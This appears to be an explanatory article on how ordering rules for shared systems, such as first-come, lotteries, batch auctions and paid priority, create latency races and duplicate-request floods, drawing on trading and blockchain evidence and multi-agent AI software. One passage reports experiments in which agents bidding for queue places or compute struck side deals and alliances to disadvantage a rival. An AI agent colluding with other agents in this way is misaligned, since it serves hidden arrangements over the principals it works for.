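# Ordering rules for competing AI agent requests and the racing incentives they create

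## What is an ordering rule, and why do AI agents compete over it?

An ordering rule determines which of several competing requests to a shared system takes effect first. Every booking site, database and stock exchange has one, even if nobody chose it. These rules now also affect AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks by calling tools and online services. Many agents can request the same thing within the same second.

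Ten agents might all want the same slot, such as the last appointment of the day at a repair shop. Each acts for a different principal, the person or organisation it works for. The slot is worth $10 to each principal, and sending a request costs one cent. If every agent sends one request, they spend ten cents in all and one principal gains $10. Because the slot is worth the same to every principal, their combined net gain depends on how much the agents spend on requests, not on which agent wins.

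Suppose each agent starts with one chance in ten. An agent that raised its chance to two in ten would gain a dollar on average, so spending anything less than a dollar looks worthwhile. The other nine can make the same calculation. If all ten spend another 99 cents on faster connections or extra copies of the request, their chances return to one in ten, and the group has paid $10 in total for a slot worth $10. Economists call this rent dissipation, the loss of a prize's value through what competitors spend to win it. The ordering rule determines which purchases help an agent win.

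### When order matters

Agents are in contention when a system cannot grant all their requests, or when the order of the requests changes the result. Two agents that try to book the last seat on a flight are in contention, because the airline gives the seat to whichever booking it handles first. Looking up the departure time causes no contention, since both agents get the same answer in either order. Contention can also occur when both requests succeed. If one agent counts the free seats while another books one, the count depends on which request the airline handles first.

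Requests are usually sorted into reads and writes. For systems of several agents, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a read as leaving the shared environment unchanged and a write as modifying it. Reads alone cannot conflict. Contention should cause more problems for language-model agents than for ordinary programs because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model reasons for seconds or minutes before making a tool call that takes milliseconds. An agent that sees a free seat, thinks for a minute and then books may be relying on a seat map that other agents have since changed several times.

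In the simulated worlds of *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), contention arises when requests that are each valid cannot all succeed together. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models two agents whose current payoffs are unrelated, and who become rivals only because both want the same future assignment. Scarce tool access or computing budgets would also make them rivals.

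### Choosing a rule means choosing a contest

Five families of rule cover most of what designers use or propose.

| Ordering rule | Which of the ten agents gets the slot | What the agents compete on |
|---|---|---|
| First-come, first-served | The one whose request reaches the system earliest | Speed, and the number of copies sent when arrival times vary by chance |
| Fixed order | The one that ranks highest by something other than arrival time, such as its identifier or a hash (a number computed from the request's text) | Holding a well-placed identifier, or rewording the request until its hash ranks well |
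| Lottery | One drawn at random | The number of entries or of identities |
| Batch auction | The highest bidder among all requests that arrive within a short interval | Bids, with some advantage left for speed near the close |
| Paid priority | The one that attaches the largest priority fee, an extra payment that moves a request forward | Money |

The last column follows an argument by Schlegel (2023). *Transaction Ordering Auctions* is a theoretical paper from Flashbots, a company that works on the ordering of blockchain transactions. It treats every ordering rule as a contest in the economist's sense, in which participants make an effort to produce a signal and the system ranks them by that signal. The signal may be a timestamp, a bid or a set of transaction identifiers, and participants will put effort into whichever one improves their chances. A designer therefore cannot avoid the contest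 by picking a rule that looks neutral, and Schlegel concludes that "we need to decide on what dimension we want them to compete".

In Schlegel's basic case, two bidders race, and the one whose transaction comes later gets nothing. The ten-agent case has the same form with more competitors, but it lacks a benefit that Schlegel counts in favour of first-come ordering. In a market, a trader who hurries brings new outside information into prices sooner, which may benefit other people. When ten agents hurry to book an appointment, nobody learns anything sooner, and speed only moves the appointment from one principal to another.

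The contest framing also leaves out manipulation by the system's operator, because Schlegel assumes that the operator applies the rule as stated. An operator who can see and rearrange requests can profit regardless of any contestant's effort, and much of the history of blockchain trading concerns the temptation to do so.

Real systems often combine these families of rules. Schlegel mentions first-come ordering in time buckets, with a random order inside each bucket. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a scheduler that sets up matches between game-playing agents. About every four minutes, it sorts the waiting requests by the health of the connection to the model, then by round and seed, and uses a random key only to break any remaining ties.

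Language-model agents may also find their own ways to compete. *SCARCE* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents bid for places in a queue. In one log, three agents had tied at 250, and one offered to back a rival for the better place in return for favourable treatment in a later round. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents competed for scarce computing time and could pay for priority. One of them worked out an alliance with a second agent that would leave the third without cheap hours. These single episodes don't show how often agents behave this way, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent will simply accept its place in a queue.

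### Terms and evidence from trading

Most of the vocabulary comes from financial markets and blockchains. Latency is the delay between sending a request and its arrival. In a latency race, parties spend resources to make their requests arrive before their rivals' requests. Duplicate requests, also called spam, are extra copies that an agent sends only to raise the chance that one wins. An agent can join a latency race or send duplicates without knowing anything about its rivals.

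Front-running means seeing another party's pending request and getting one's own request ahead of it for gain. If agent A sees that agent B is about to take the $10 slot, A can take it first and offer it to B for $9. Back-running means placing a request directly behind another party's to profit from the change it makes. For example, an agent might wait for B's booking to go through, then immediately take the older appointment that B gives back.

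A blockchain is a ledger that many computers jointly maintain and extend in blocks of transactions. Whoever assembles a block chooses the order of the transactions in it. On some networks, a single server called the sequencer orders all transactions. Transactions that users have sent wait in the mempool until they are ordered. The mempool can be private or public. The Defiant's *What is Maximal Extractable Value (MEV)?* explains that transactions users broadcast openly on Ethereum wait in a public mempool.

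Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing or influencing the order of transactions. Ethereum's documentation, *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, also counts profit from including or excluding transactions, but not the normal block reward and fees. The "M" first stood for "miner", because miners had this power until Ethereum passed it to operators called validators. Peter Kerstens, a European Commission adviser who helped draft the EU's crypto rules, wrote in a comment reproduced by Ledger Insights that MEV is not always market abuse, but that trading on the pending transactions one sees in the mempool very likely amounts to front-running.

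Most of the evidence on ordering rules comes from blockchains and exchanges, for several reasons. The participants are strangers who trade for their own profit, so nobody can simply tell them to stop racing. What they win can be measured in money. A public blockchain permanently records which transactions ran, in what order and at what fee, and exchanges log the messages they receive. First-come ordering is also the standard choice in traditional finance, as Schlegel notes, so its effects have had a long time to develop.

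Almost no comparable records exist for AI agents. Chen and colleagues searched thirty archived runs of language-model agents in small simulated worlds, with 5,379 proposed actions, and found no valid case of two agents competing for the same place. When they replayed the recorded steps under five different ordering rules, each agent ended every step in the same position under all five. Their findings about ordering therefore come from scripted agents, which follow fixed instructions and don't use a model. Trading firms have built their business around speed, whereas a language model may spend a minute thinking before it acts, so applying findings from one setting to the other requires justification.

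### How agent software orders requests today

Developers of agent software have mostly taken their ordering rules from databases and operating systems. The simplest tool is the lock, a marker that gives one agent sole use of something until the agent releases it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set sixteen copies of Anthropic's model to work on one program. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git forced the second to pick another, so in practice tasks were assigned first-come, first-served. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, similarly describes agents taking the next free task when they finish their work, with a file lock to settle simultaneous claims.

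Locks worked badly at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. More prompting did not help, according to a follow-up by Cursor. The team then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which agents read freely but a write fails if the data has changed since the agent last read it. This also favours whoever comes first, because the earlier write stands and the slower agent must try again. Lin found the method more robust than locks, but the agents kept to small, safe changes, and the company moved to having planner agents create tasks and worker agents carry them out.

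Failed attempts waste a lot of time and tokens when each one contains minutes of reasoning. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CoAgent* on ten workloads with heavy contention. With locks, agents deadlocked, each waiting for a lock another held, 0.81 times per trial, and the system ran only 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time. The optimistic method was slower than running one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. Without any control, the agents were fast, but only 13 percent of trials produced correct results.

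CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built in response, ranks the agents in a fixed order at launch. The software then steers the result towards what the agents would have produced by working one at a time in that order. If an early-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later agent is notified and repairs only the affected steps. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as agents working serially, and its correctness was within 5 percent of theirs. Irreversible actions, such as payments, have to wait until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. This is a small delay when the agents all belong to one owner, but if the ten agents had to pay for the slot, their rank would decide who got it.

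Model providers also ration the right to send requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out caps on requests and tokens per minute for each customer organisation. The allowance refills continuously up to a maximum. A request that exceeds the allowance gets an error, which usually includes the number of seconds to wait. A separate limit can block a sudden burst of requests even when the customer is below the cap. AWS advises developers who use Claude through its platform to retry with exponential backoff and jitter, which means waiting about twice as long after each failure and adding a small random delay so that the agents do not all retry at once.

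Retrying follows an unwritten ordering rule that gives capacity to the next request to arrive after the allowance refills. The caps apply to organisations, so the competing agents are those that share an account. In *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a Stanford student project, Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De ran thirty sessions against a tight shared request limit. Sessions that retried independently produced about six times as many throttled attempts as sessions that used a common queue.

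*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler of the same name that combines most of these tools. The team built it after an incident in April 2026, when they started eleven coding agents on a single Anthropic account key. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The team concluded that all eleven would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

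HiveMind sits between the agents and the model provider. Its admission control holds requests back when the number of active requests reaches a ceiling. The ceiling rises slowly while responses are quick and halves when responses slow down or fail, a method that internet traffic control has used for decades. HiveMind also tracks the provider's limits, gives each agent a token budget, and retries failed requests itself so that the errors never reach the agents. Its task queue uses a mixed ordering rule. Tasks marked critical go first, then high, normal and low. Within each level, the task expected to use the fewest tokens goes first, and creation time breaks any remaining ties.

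In tests with ten or more agents, 73 to 100 percent of them failed without the HiveMind scheduler and 0 to 18 percent failed with it. Most of the improvement came from retrying; when the team switched it off in a replay of the April incident, 64 percent of the agents failed. These figures deserve some caution because they come from an imitation of a provider's service, and because the paper gives two failure rates for the complete system in that same replay, 18 percent in one place and zero in another. On two real servers running small local models, every agent finished with or without HiveMind, so those runs could only show that the scheduler adds little delay.

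### Correct results and the incentive to race

The software in the last few paragraphs solves the engineering problem of keeping shared state uncorrupted, and shared services running, when several agents act at once. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the corruption by submitting requests from four users, in every possible order, to a resource with room for one, two, three or four. An older version of their software admitted too many users in all 72 cases where demand exceeded capacity. Two repaired versions never did. One handled the requests one by one and filled the available places. The other rejected every user whenever there were too many, which was correct but left the resource empty.

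To an engineer, it hardly matters which agent wins, and that is the right attitude when the agents share one goal. Lyu and colleagues count a run as correct if its result matches at least one serial order of the agents. According to UT Austin lecture slides on running coding agents in parallel, "any atomic claim" will work, meaning any claim that another agent cannot interrupt halfway.

Removing the incentive to race is an economic problem that even a perfect lock does not solve. With a lock on the $10 slot, exactly one of the ten agents will get it, with no double booking or damaged records, but each agent can still gain up to $10 by arriving first. Conversely, a lottery could remove the advantage of speed, but careless code could still confirm two winners.

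Some rules that work well for one owner would also work differently among rivals. HiveMind takes each task's priority level when it is submitted, which works when the person setting the levels wants all the tasks done. Ten competing principals would presumably all choose "critical". The queue would then order their tasks by estimated cost and creation time, giving each principal a reason to make its estimated costs look low and to submit early. The remedy for the April incident has the same limit. One owner can tell eleven agents to start five seconds apart without losing anything, but among ten rivals under first-come ordering, an agent that waits five seconds has most likely given up the slot.

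## How much do competitors spend on speed when the first request wins?

A modern stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price. Traders send messages to add, accept or cancel offers, and the exchange handles the messages one at a time as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015) that this rule alone rewards speed, even when every trader learns the same thing at the same moment.

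### How public news creates a prize

A market maker, a firm that stands ready to trade with anyone, might offer to buy a share worth $100 for $99.99 and sell it for $100.01. The gap between the two prices is the bid-ask spread. Investors who need to trade accept these prices, and the market maker earns one cent on each share they trade.

Then news raises the share's value to $100.11. In the paper's main example, the news is a jump in the price of a Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500 index, and the share is in a New York fund that tracks the same index. Ten fast firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same instant. The offer to sell at $100.01 is now stale, and anyone who accepts it gains ten cents at the market maker's expense. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while the other nine send messages to accept it, which traders call sniping.

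Suppose all ten messages leave at the same moment and travel over equally good equipment. The exchange still has to handle one of them first. If it handles the cancellation first, the market maker avoids the loss. If it handles any of the other nine first, a sniper gets the ten cents. The market maker therefore loses nine races out of ten.

These firms all have the same information. The market maker loses money because the exchange processes simultaneous messages one by one, whereas earlier theories of the bid-ask spread attributed such losses to some customers having private information. If the exchange collected the messages and treated them as simultaneous, the snipers would have to compete on price. Budish and colleagues recommend batch auctions for this reason.

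### Why spending rises to the size of the prize

Suppose 1,000 investors a day each trade one share with the market maker, and 100 pieces of news a day each move the share's value by 11 cents. Each piece of news starts a race for 10 cents, so the daily prize is $10. Being fast costs each firm $1 a day.

With ten fast firms, each of the nine snipers wins ten races a day and earns $1, which just covers the $1 it spends on speed. The market maker collects $10 from investors and loses 90 races at ten cents each, so it also has $1 left to cover its speed. With eight fast firms, each would earn $1.25 and a ninth would want to join. An eleventh firm would reduce everyone's share to about 91 cents, less than speed costs. Entry therefore stops at ten firms, which together spend $10 on speed, the same amount as the prize.

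The general version needs two conditions. Let *I* be the number of investor trades a day, *h* the market maker's earnings per trade, *J* the number of news events, *L* the gain from sniping after each event, *N* the number of fast firms and *c* the daily cost of speed.

- A firm must do equally well as a market maker or as a sniper, or it would switch. A market maker earns *I* × *h* minus its losses in the races it fails to win, *J* × *L* × (*N* − 1)/*N*. A sniper earns *J* × *L*/*N*. The two are equal when *I* × *h* = *J* × *L*.
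- Firms enter until a sniper's earnings only just cover the cost of speed, so *J* × *L*/*N* = *c*.

Together these give *N* × *c* = *J* × *L* = *I* × *h*. Total spending on speed equals the prize, and investors pay for all of it through the spread. In the example, the market maker has to charge one cent because it would earn more by sniping if it charged less, and a competitor would undercut it if it charged more. Without sniping, competition would drive the spread to zero in this simple model.

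The threat of sniping also makes market makers offer fewer shares. A market maker with a stale offer to sell 1,000 shares can lose money on all 1,000, but few investors want to buy that many.

Budish and colleagues compare the firms' position to a prisoner's dilemma. If all ten firms agreed not to buy speed, each would still win a tenth of the races and keep its dollar. But a single firm that broke the agreement could spend $1 and win every race, collecting $10 a day.

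The prize remains when technology improves, because a firm's chance of winning depends on its speed relative to its rivals. Suppose a new link makes messages faster but raises the cost of staying competitive to $2 a day. Firms that keep the old link lose every race and leave. The value of each stale offer and the number of news events stay the same, so the prize is still $10, now enough to support five firms at $2 each. Messages arrive sooner, but total spending and the spread investors pay are unchanged.

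### The race between Chicago and New York

In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. Budish and colleagues quote an industry observer as saying that anyone trading in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead". By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, and the cable was obsolete.

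Budish and colleagues searched exchange price records from 2005 to 2011 for moments when the Chicago future had moved and the New York fund had not yet followed. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over a day or an hour, but their movements over a single millisecond were practically uncorrelated. In the 2013 draft, they count about a thousand profitable gaps a day on average and value them at roughly $75 million a year for this one pair of securities.

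The records also support the claim that faster technology does not reduce the profit available from being first. The median gap shortened every year, from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median profit from it stayed near 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of gaps rose and fell almost entirely with market volatility.

Price records show when a profit was available but not who tried to take it. Data from one well-known pair of securities also cannot show how much of all trading consists of races.

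### Finding the losers of a race

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, got around both problems by using exchange messages, which include failed attempts as well as successful ones. An order book changes only when a message succeeds, so it doesn't show when a trader tries to accept an offer that has just gone, or to cancel one that somebody has just accepted. But the exchange sends that trader a failure notice. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, including these notices, for 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The data cover the 350 largest British listed companies and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

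The team counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, with at least one succeeding and one failing. At least one of them had to be trying to trade rather than just cancel an order. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), with a cap of 500.

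The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest London-listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Together, the races in an average share lasted 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 percent of the value traded in the index. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money for the winner, based on the shares' value one second later.

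Six firms won 82 percent of the races, and the same six also suffered most of the losses. This fits the model, in which fast firms sometimes win and sometimes lose while slow firms hardly compete. Unlike in the simple example, many market makers never joined the race. Firms outside the top six had posted 58 percent of the offers that traders took in races, but they tried to cancel in fewer than 8 percent of cases. Presumably they learned that their price was stale only after losing the trade. Much of the money therefore moved from slower firms to faster ones.

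Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, a basis point being a hundredth of one percent. That is about £41,900 for every £1 billion traded. The team estimates that removing the races would cut the cost of trading that investors pay through the spread by 17 percent. These estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| Time window for a race | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of trading value, all 350 companies | Race profits, basis points of all trading | Estimated cut in trading cost without races |
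|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method (about 200 microseconds) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A wide window may include traders who were reacting to something newer, while a narrow one excludes real competitors with slightly slower equipment. The main method uses a fairly cautious window.

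Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in all British shares produce profits of about £60 million a year. They extend the estimate to the world's stock markets by assuming that race profits scale with trading volume in the same way everywhere, which gives about $5 billion a year, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The global figure is their weakest result. It ignores differences between countries' markets and leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, where races may be just as common.

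These figures measure the prize for being first, not what firms spent on speed. Spending equals the prize only if firms keep entering until nobody makes a profit. Six firms win most races, so some of the $5 billion probably remains as profit. Some of the spending is also income for others, such as exchanges that rent out space beside their computers and sell direct data feeds. The evidence that the prize is large and persistent is therefore better than the evidence that competition wastes all of it.

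Traders now race over much smaller units of time. Network switches at Eurex, a large European derivatives exchange, begin forwarding a message before it has fully arrived. Eurex's *Insights into trading system dynamics* explains that the first bytes reserve the message's place, which gives traders a reason to send messages just to hold a place. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*, a firm can start an order early and abandon it nanoseconds later if the news turns out wrong.

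Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, accused rivals of doing this with deliberately malformed messages. Mosaic estimated that the technique gave them an advantage of about 3.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and brought them hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths of a Second*. Eurex called the claims baseless. It later told clients that it would change how it monitors this traffic from April 2026, and market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* expected the change to end the technique.

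### When luck also decides the winner

In about 4 percent of the London races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, because small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed their order. The larger these delays are relative to the speed advantage a trader can buy, the less the trader gains by buying it.

*Shared Sequencing and Latency Competition as a Noisy Contest* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2023) builds this randomness into a model of blockchain trading. Two traders want to profit from a price difference between two blockchains, which requires one transaction on each. A trader must be first on both chains to complete the trade, which is worth *v*. Each trader chooses an amount of speed, *s*, at a cost that rises more and more steeply. A random amount is then added to or subtracted from each trader's speed, and the trader with the higher total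 goes first. Both traders pay for their speed even if they lose.

The question is what happens if the two chains, which each had their own first-come sequencer, start to share one. A trader should buy speed until one more unit costs as much as it is expected to bring in. With a shared sequencer, a single message decides both transactions, and the traders stop where

C′(*s*) = f(0) × *v*.

C′(*s*) is the cost of an additional unit of speed, and f(0) is how much that unit raises the chance of winning when the traders are level. With two separate sequencers, coming first at one is useful only if the trader also comes first at the other, which happens half the time. The return on speed at each sequencer is therefore half as large:

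C′(*s*) = f(0) × *v*/2.

With two separate sequencers, each trader pays for speed twice, but the incentive to be fast is enough weaker that total spending is lower than with a shared sequencer. If cost rises with the square of speed, sharing doubles the spending. For a trade worth $10 and f(0) equal to 0.2, each trader spends $1 with a shared sequencer and 50 cents in total with two separate ones. Doubling the size of the random delays would cut both amounts to a quarter.

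Mamageishvili and Schlegel state this result for trades above a minimum value, but they appear to have reversed the condition. Spending in their formula grows faster than *v*, so the traders can cover their costs only up to a maximum value, which is $50 in this example.

Sharing a sequencer can leave traders better off even when it leads them to spend more on speed. With separate sequencers, half the time each trader comes first on one chain and neither completes the trade, whereas with a shared sequencer one of them always does. In the example, the traders' combined gain after paying for speed is $8 with sharing and $4 without it. Other people benefit only if the completed trade is useful to them, for instance by bringing prices on the two chains into line.

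### The case for fast trading

The same consideration is central to the defence of speed on exchanges. Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, meaning that investors can trade more easily and at lower cost. For instance, a fast firm that buys in New York after a jump in Chicago brings the New York price up to date sooner. Computers have also largely replaced the people who once stood between buyers and sellers. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading clearly lowered trading costs, although most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

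Budish and colleagues don't dispute that history. They say that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than before electronic trading. Firms use the same technology to post good prices and to snipe stale ones, and an exchange could remove the reward for sniping while still letting firms post good prices. On price discovery, they answer that a few milliseconds hardly matter because a company's prospects change much more slowly. This is convincing when the Chicago price has already made the news public, but less so when a fast firm works something out before anyone else. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two cases is blurred.

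The London data support the claim that races raise the cost of posting prices. Traders earned about 0.24 basis points on average when their standing offers were accepted outside races, but lost about 1.83 when they were accepted during races. Even the six fastest firms lost money on the offers that rivals took in races. However, Aquilina and colleagues calculated the 17 percent saving with a formula, assuming that market makers would pass the whole benefit on to investors. They did not observe an exchange before and after it ended its races.

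### What a race needs

This kind of race requires, first, a winner-takes-all prize. The first message to reach a stale offer can take all of it, leaving nothing for one that arrives microseconds later. If the repair shop in the earlier example had ten equally good appointments for its ten customers, an agent would lose nothing by arriving second. If the first agent got an appointment worth $10 and the second got one worth $9, an agent would gain only $1 by arriving first.

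The competitors also need a common trigger that makes them act at the same time. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that if messages arrived at random, two potentially competing messages for an average FTSE 100 share would fall within 200 microseconds of each other 1.42 times a day. They found 537 races a day. Ten agents will rarely collide if their principals want a repair at different times of the week, but they will all act at once if they are watching for the same cancellation.

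Finally, competitors will spend on speed only if money can buy it. Trading firms can pay for cables and for space beside the exchange, and an AI agent's owner might pay for a better connection or a faster model. If random delays are much larger than any advantage competitors can buy, they have less reason to spend on speed, but they may have more reason to send extra copies of a request.

The purchase also has to pay for itself. A single £2 race would not justify the cost of laying a cable, but the London firms could spread that cost over about 71,000 races a day. An agent that books one repair has no such volume, but a company running agents for thousands of principals might.

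## Why does first-come ordering produce floods of duplicate requests?

When network delays are partly random, an agent that cannot buy a faster connection can still improve its chances by sending more requests. Suppose the ten agents that want the $10 repair slot have equally good connections, and a request takes between 20 and 200 milliseconds to arrive, depending on traffic. An agent that sends twenty requests instead of one has twenty chances at a short delay. Only its fastest request has to beat its rivals, and the other nineteen arrive after the slot is taken.

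### How many copies each agent sends

*Does Timeboost Reduce MEV-Related Spam?* (Zhu, 2025) models this contest for traders on Arbitrum, a blockchain that ordered transactions purely by arrival time until April 2025. Each trader decides how many copies of one transaction to send, and the delay of each copy varies independently. If all the copies are sent at the same time and their delays follow the same distribution, each is equally likely to arrive first, so a trader's chance of winning equals their share of all the copies.

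Let *V* be the value of the prize, *c* the cost of a copy and *n* the number of agents. An agent that sends *k* copies, while its rivals send *K* between them, can expect to gain

*V* × *k*/(*k* + *K*) − *c* × *k*.

As with speed, the agent should stop where one more copy costs as much as it is expected to bring in:

*V* × *K*/(*k* + *K*)² = *c*.

If all the agents make the same calculation, each sends *k* copies and faces *K* = (*n* − 1) × *k* copies from the others. Solving for *k* gives

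*k* = *V* × (*n* − 1)/(*n*² × *c*).

If ten agents compete for a slot worth $10 and each copy of a request costs one cent, each agent sends 90 copies. The shop receives 900 requests and the agents spend a total of $9 competing for the slot, but each still has a one in ten chance of winning it.

Each agent has an incentive to send more than one copy of its request. If the other nine agents sent one copy each, the tenth would do best to send about 86, which would give it about a 90% chance of winning for 86 cents. Once every agent sends 90 copies, a 91st would cost a cent but add slightly less than that to an agent's expected winnings, so no agent gains by sending more.

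Total spending in this equilibrium is *V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*, so two agents would spend $5 between them and a hundred would spend $9.90. The total does not depend on the cost of a copy. If copies cost a tenth of a cent, the ten agents would still spend $9, but they would send 9,000 copies. The agents would be no better off, and the shop would have to handle ten times as many requests.

Larger random delays weaken the incentive to buy speed but not the incentive to send copies, because each copy still has the same chance as any other of being first. An operator who adds random delays to discourage a latency race could therefore get a flood of duplicates instead.

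The calculation depends on the delays being independent. Copies sent over one connection at the same moment often meet the same traffic, so the twentieth copy helps less than the first. An agent can recover some of the benefit by sending copies from different places.

Zhu's fees also differ from the flat one cent used here. The winning transaction costs a full fee, *g*, and each failed copy costs only a fraction *r* of that fee. Every copy therefore costs at least *r* × *g*, and the winning one costs another (1 − *r*) × *g*. For an opportunity worth *v*, Zhu's result is the formula above with *V* = *v* − (1 − *r*) × *g* and *c* = *r* × *g*. The flat charge is the limiting case *r* = 1, in which a failed copy costs the full fee. If the full fee were one cent and a failed copy cost half a cent, the ten agents would send about 1,800 copies instead of 900. As the fee for a failed copy approaches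 zero, the number of copies grows without limit.

### Trying before there is anything to win

So far the agents have known that the slot was free. Suppose instead that a customer will cancel at some unannounced time during the day, and an agent can find out only by trying to book. An agent that waits for news of the cancellation will probably be too late, so it has to keep trying to book.

*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) analyses this situation. An opportunity appears at a random moment within a fixed period, and the players cannot see it until the period ends. They can send any number of requests at any time, and each request costs the same. The first request to arrive after the opportunity appears wins it. If no request follows, an outsider takes it.

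A late request is more likely to come after the opportunity has appeared, but a rival may have taken it by then. A player can't keep to a timetable either, because a rival who knew it could get in just before each request, so the players choose their times at random. When a request costs more than about 37 percent of the prize, two players send at most one each. If requests for the $10 slot cost $4, for example, neither player would send anything in the first 40 percent of the day, because the slot would be too unlikely to have opened. If requests cost one cent, the players would send hundreds.

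Mazorra and colleagues prove that the game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which every player's expected profit is zero, however many players take part. The earliest request worth sending breaks even because the chance that the opportunity has already appeared, multiplied by the prize, equals the cost of sending the request. Later requests are more likely to arrive after the opportunity has appeared, but they also face more competition, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel out.

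If profits are zero, the players' total spending must equal their expected winnings. Those winnings are slightly less than *V* because there is a chance, below *c*/*V*, that nobody sends a request after the opportunity appears. The expected total number of requests is therefore between *V*/*c* − 1 and *V*/*c*. For the $10 slot, players send 999 to 1,000 requests on average, at a total cost of $9.99 to $10.

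The number of competitors matters much less here than in the copies contest. Two agents that know the slot is free would keep $5 of its value between them, but if they have to probe for the slot, they lose almost all of that value. Computer calculations by Mazorra and colleagues suggest that the total number of requests falls slightly as more competitors join.

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) derive the lower figure with a shorter argument in *Blockspace Under Pressure*. If *S* probing transactions and one opportunity fall into a block in random order, the opportunity is equally likely to land in any of *S* + 1 positions relative to the probes. It escapes only if it lands after the last probe. The probes together therefore catch it with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and each earns *V*/(*S* + 1) on average. If anyone can join, new probes arrive until those earnings equal the cost *c* of a probe,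 which gives *S* = *V*/*c* − 1, or 999 in the example.

Both models assume equal competitors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a bot with better equipment or a better strategy could keep some profit, so the zero-profit result is best read as applying when no bot has an advantage.

### Probing bots on Ethereum's layer-2 networks

Layer-2 networks process transactions outside Ethereum and record summaries on it, which makes them much cheaper to use. Many bots on these networks look for cyclic arbitrage, a series of trades between exchanges that ends with more of the starting token. A large purchase by an ordinary user can create such an opportunity by moving the price on one exchange. These networks keep pending transactions private, so the bots cannot detect the purchase in advance.

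A blockchain transaction can contain a small program. The bots send transactions that look up prices when they run, trade if they can make a profit, and otherwise stop. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, call this optimistic MEV because the sender does not know beforehand whether there will be a profit. They measured it on three networks, which all charge for computation in units called gas.

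| Network | Ordering | Arbitrage bots' share of gas, early 2025 | Share of the bots' attempts that led to a trade | Median gas price the bots paid, relative to Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | By fee | 55% | 12% | 1 |
| Base | By fee | 51% | 6.3% | 12 |
| Arbitrum | First-come until April 2025 | 7% | 52.6% | 20 |

On Ethereum itself, where fees are higher and bots usually work out a profitable trade before sending it, 95.8 percent of attempts led to a trade. By contrast, one bot on Optimism sent the same instructions almost eight million times and traded 8,251 times, or about once in 970 attempts. The bots used more than half the gas on both Base and Optimism but paid only 23 percent of the fees on Base and 17 percent on Optimism.

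Arbitrum, the first-come network in the table, had the least probing, which suggests that first-come ordering alone does not explain the behavior. Solmaz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. On Base and Optimism, a bot can offer a low fee to get a place near the end of a block, after other people's trades have moved prices, while on Arbitrum it has to get the timing right. Arbitrum also had a higher minimum fee and much shorter gaps between blocks, and it had not expanded its capacity as the other two had. Because the networks differ in so many ways, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ordering rule, as Wang and colleagues also warn.

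Mazorra and colleagues also apply their model to networks that rank transactions by fee and use arrival time to break ties, provided that bots can predict and match the fee of the transaction they want to follow. A flood requires extra requests to be cheap and to give the sender more chances of winning. First-come ordering provides those chances when arrival times are uncertain, but other rules can too.

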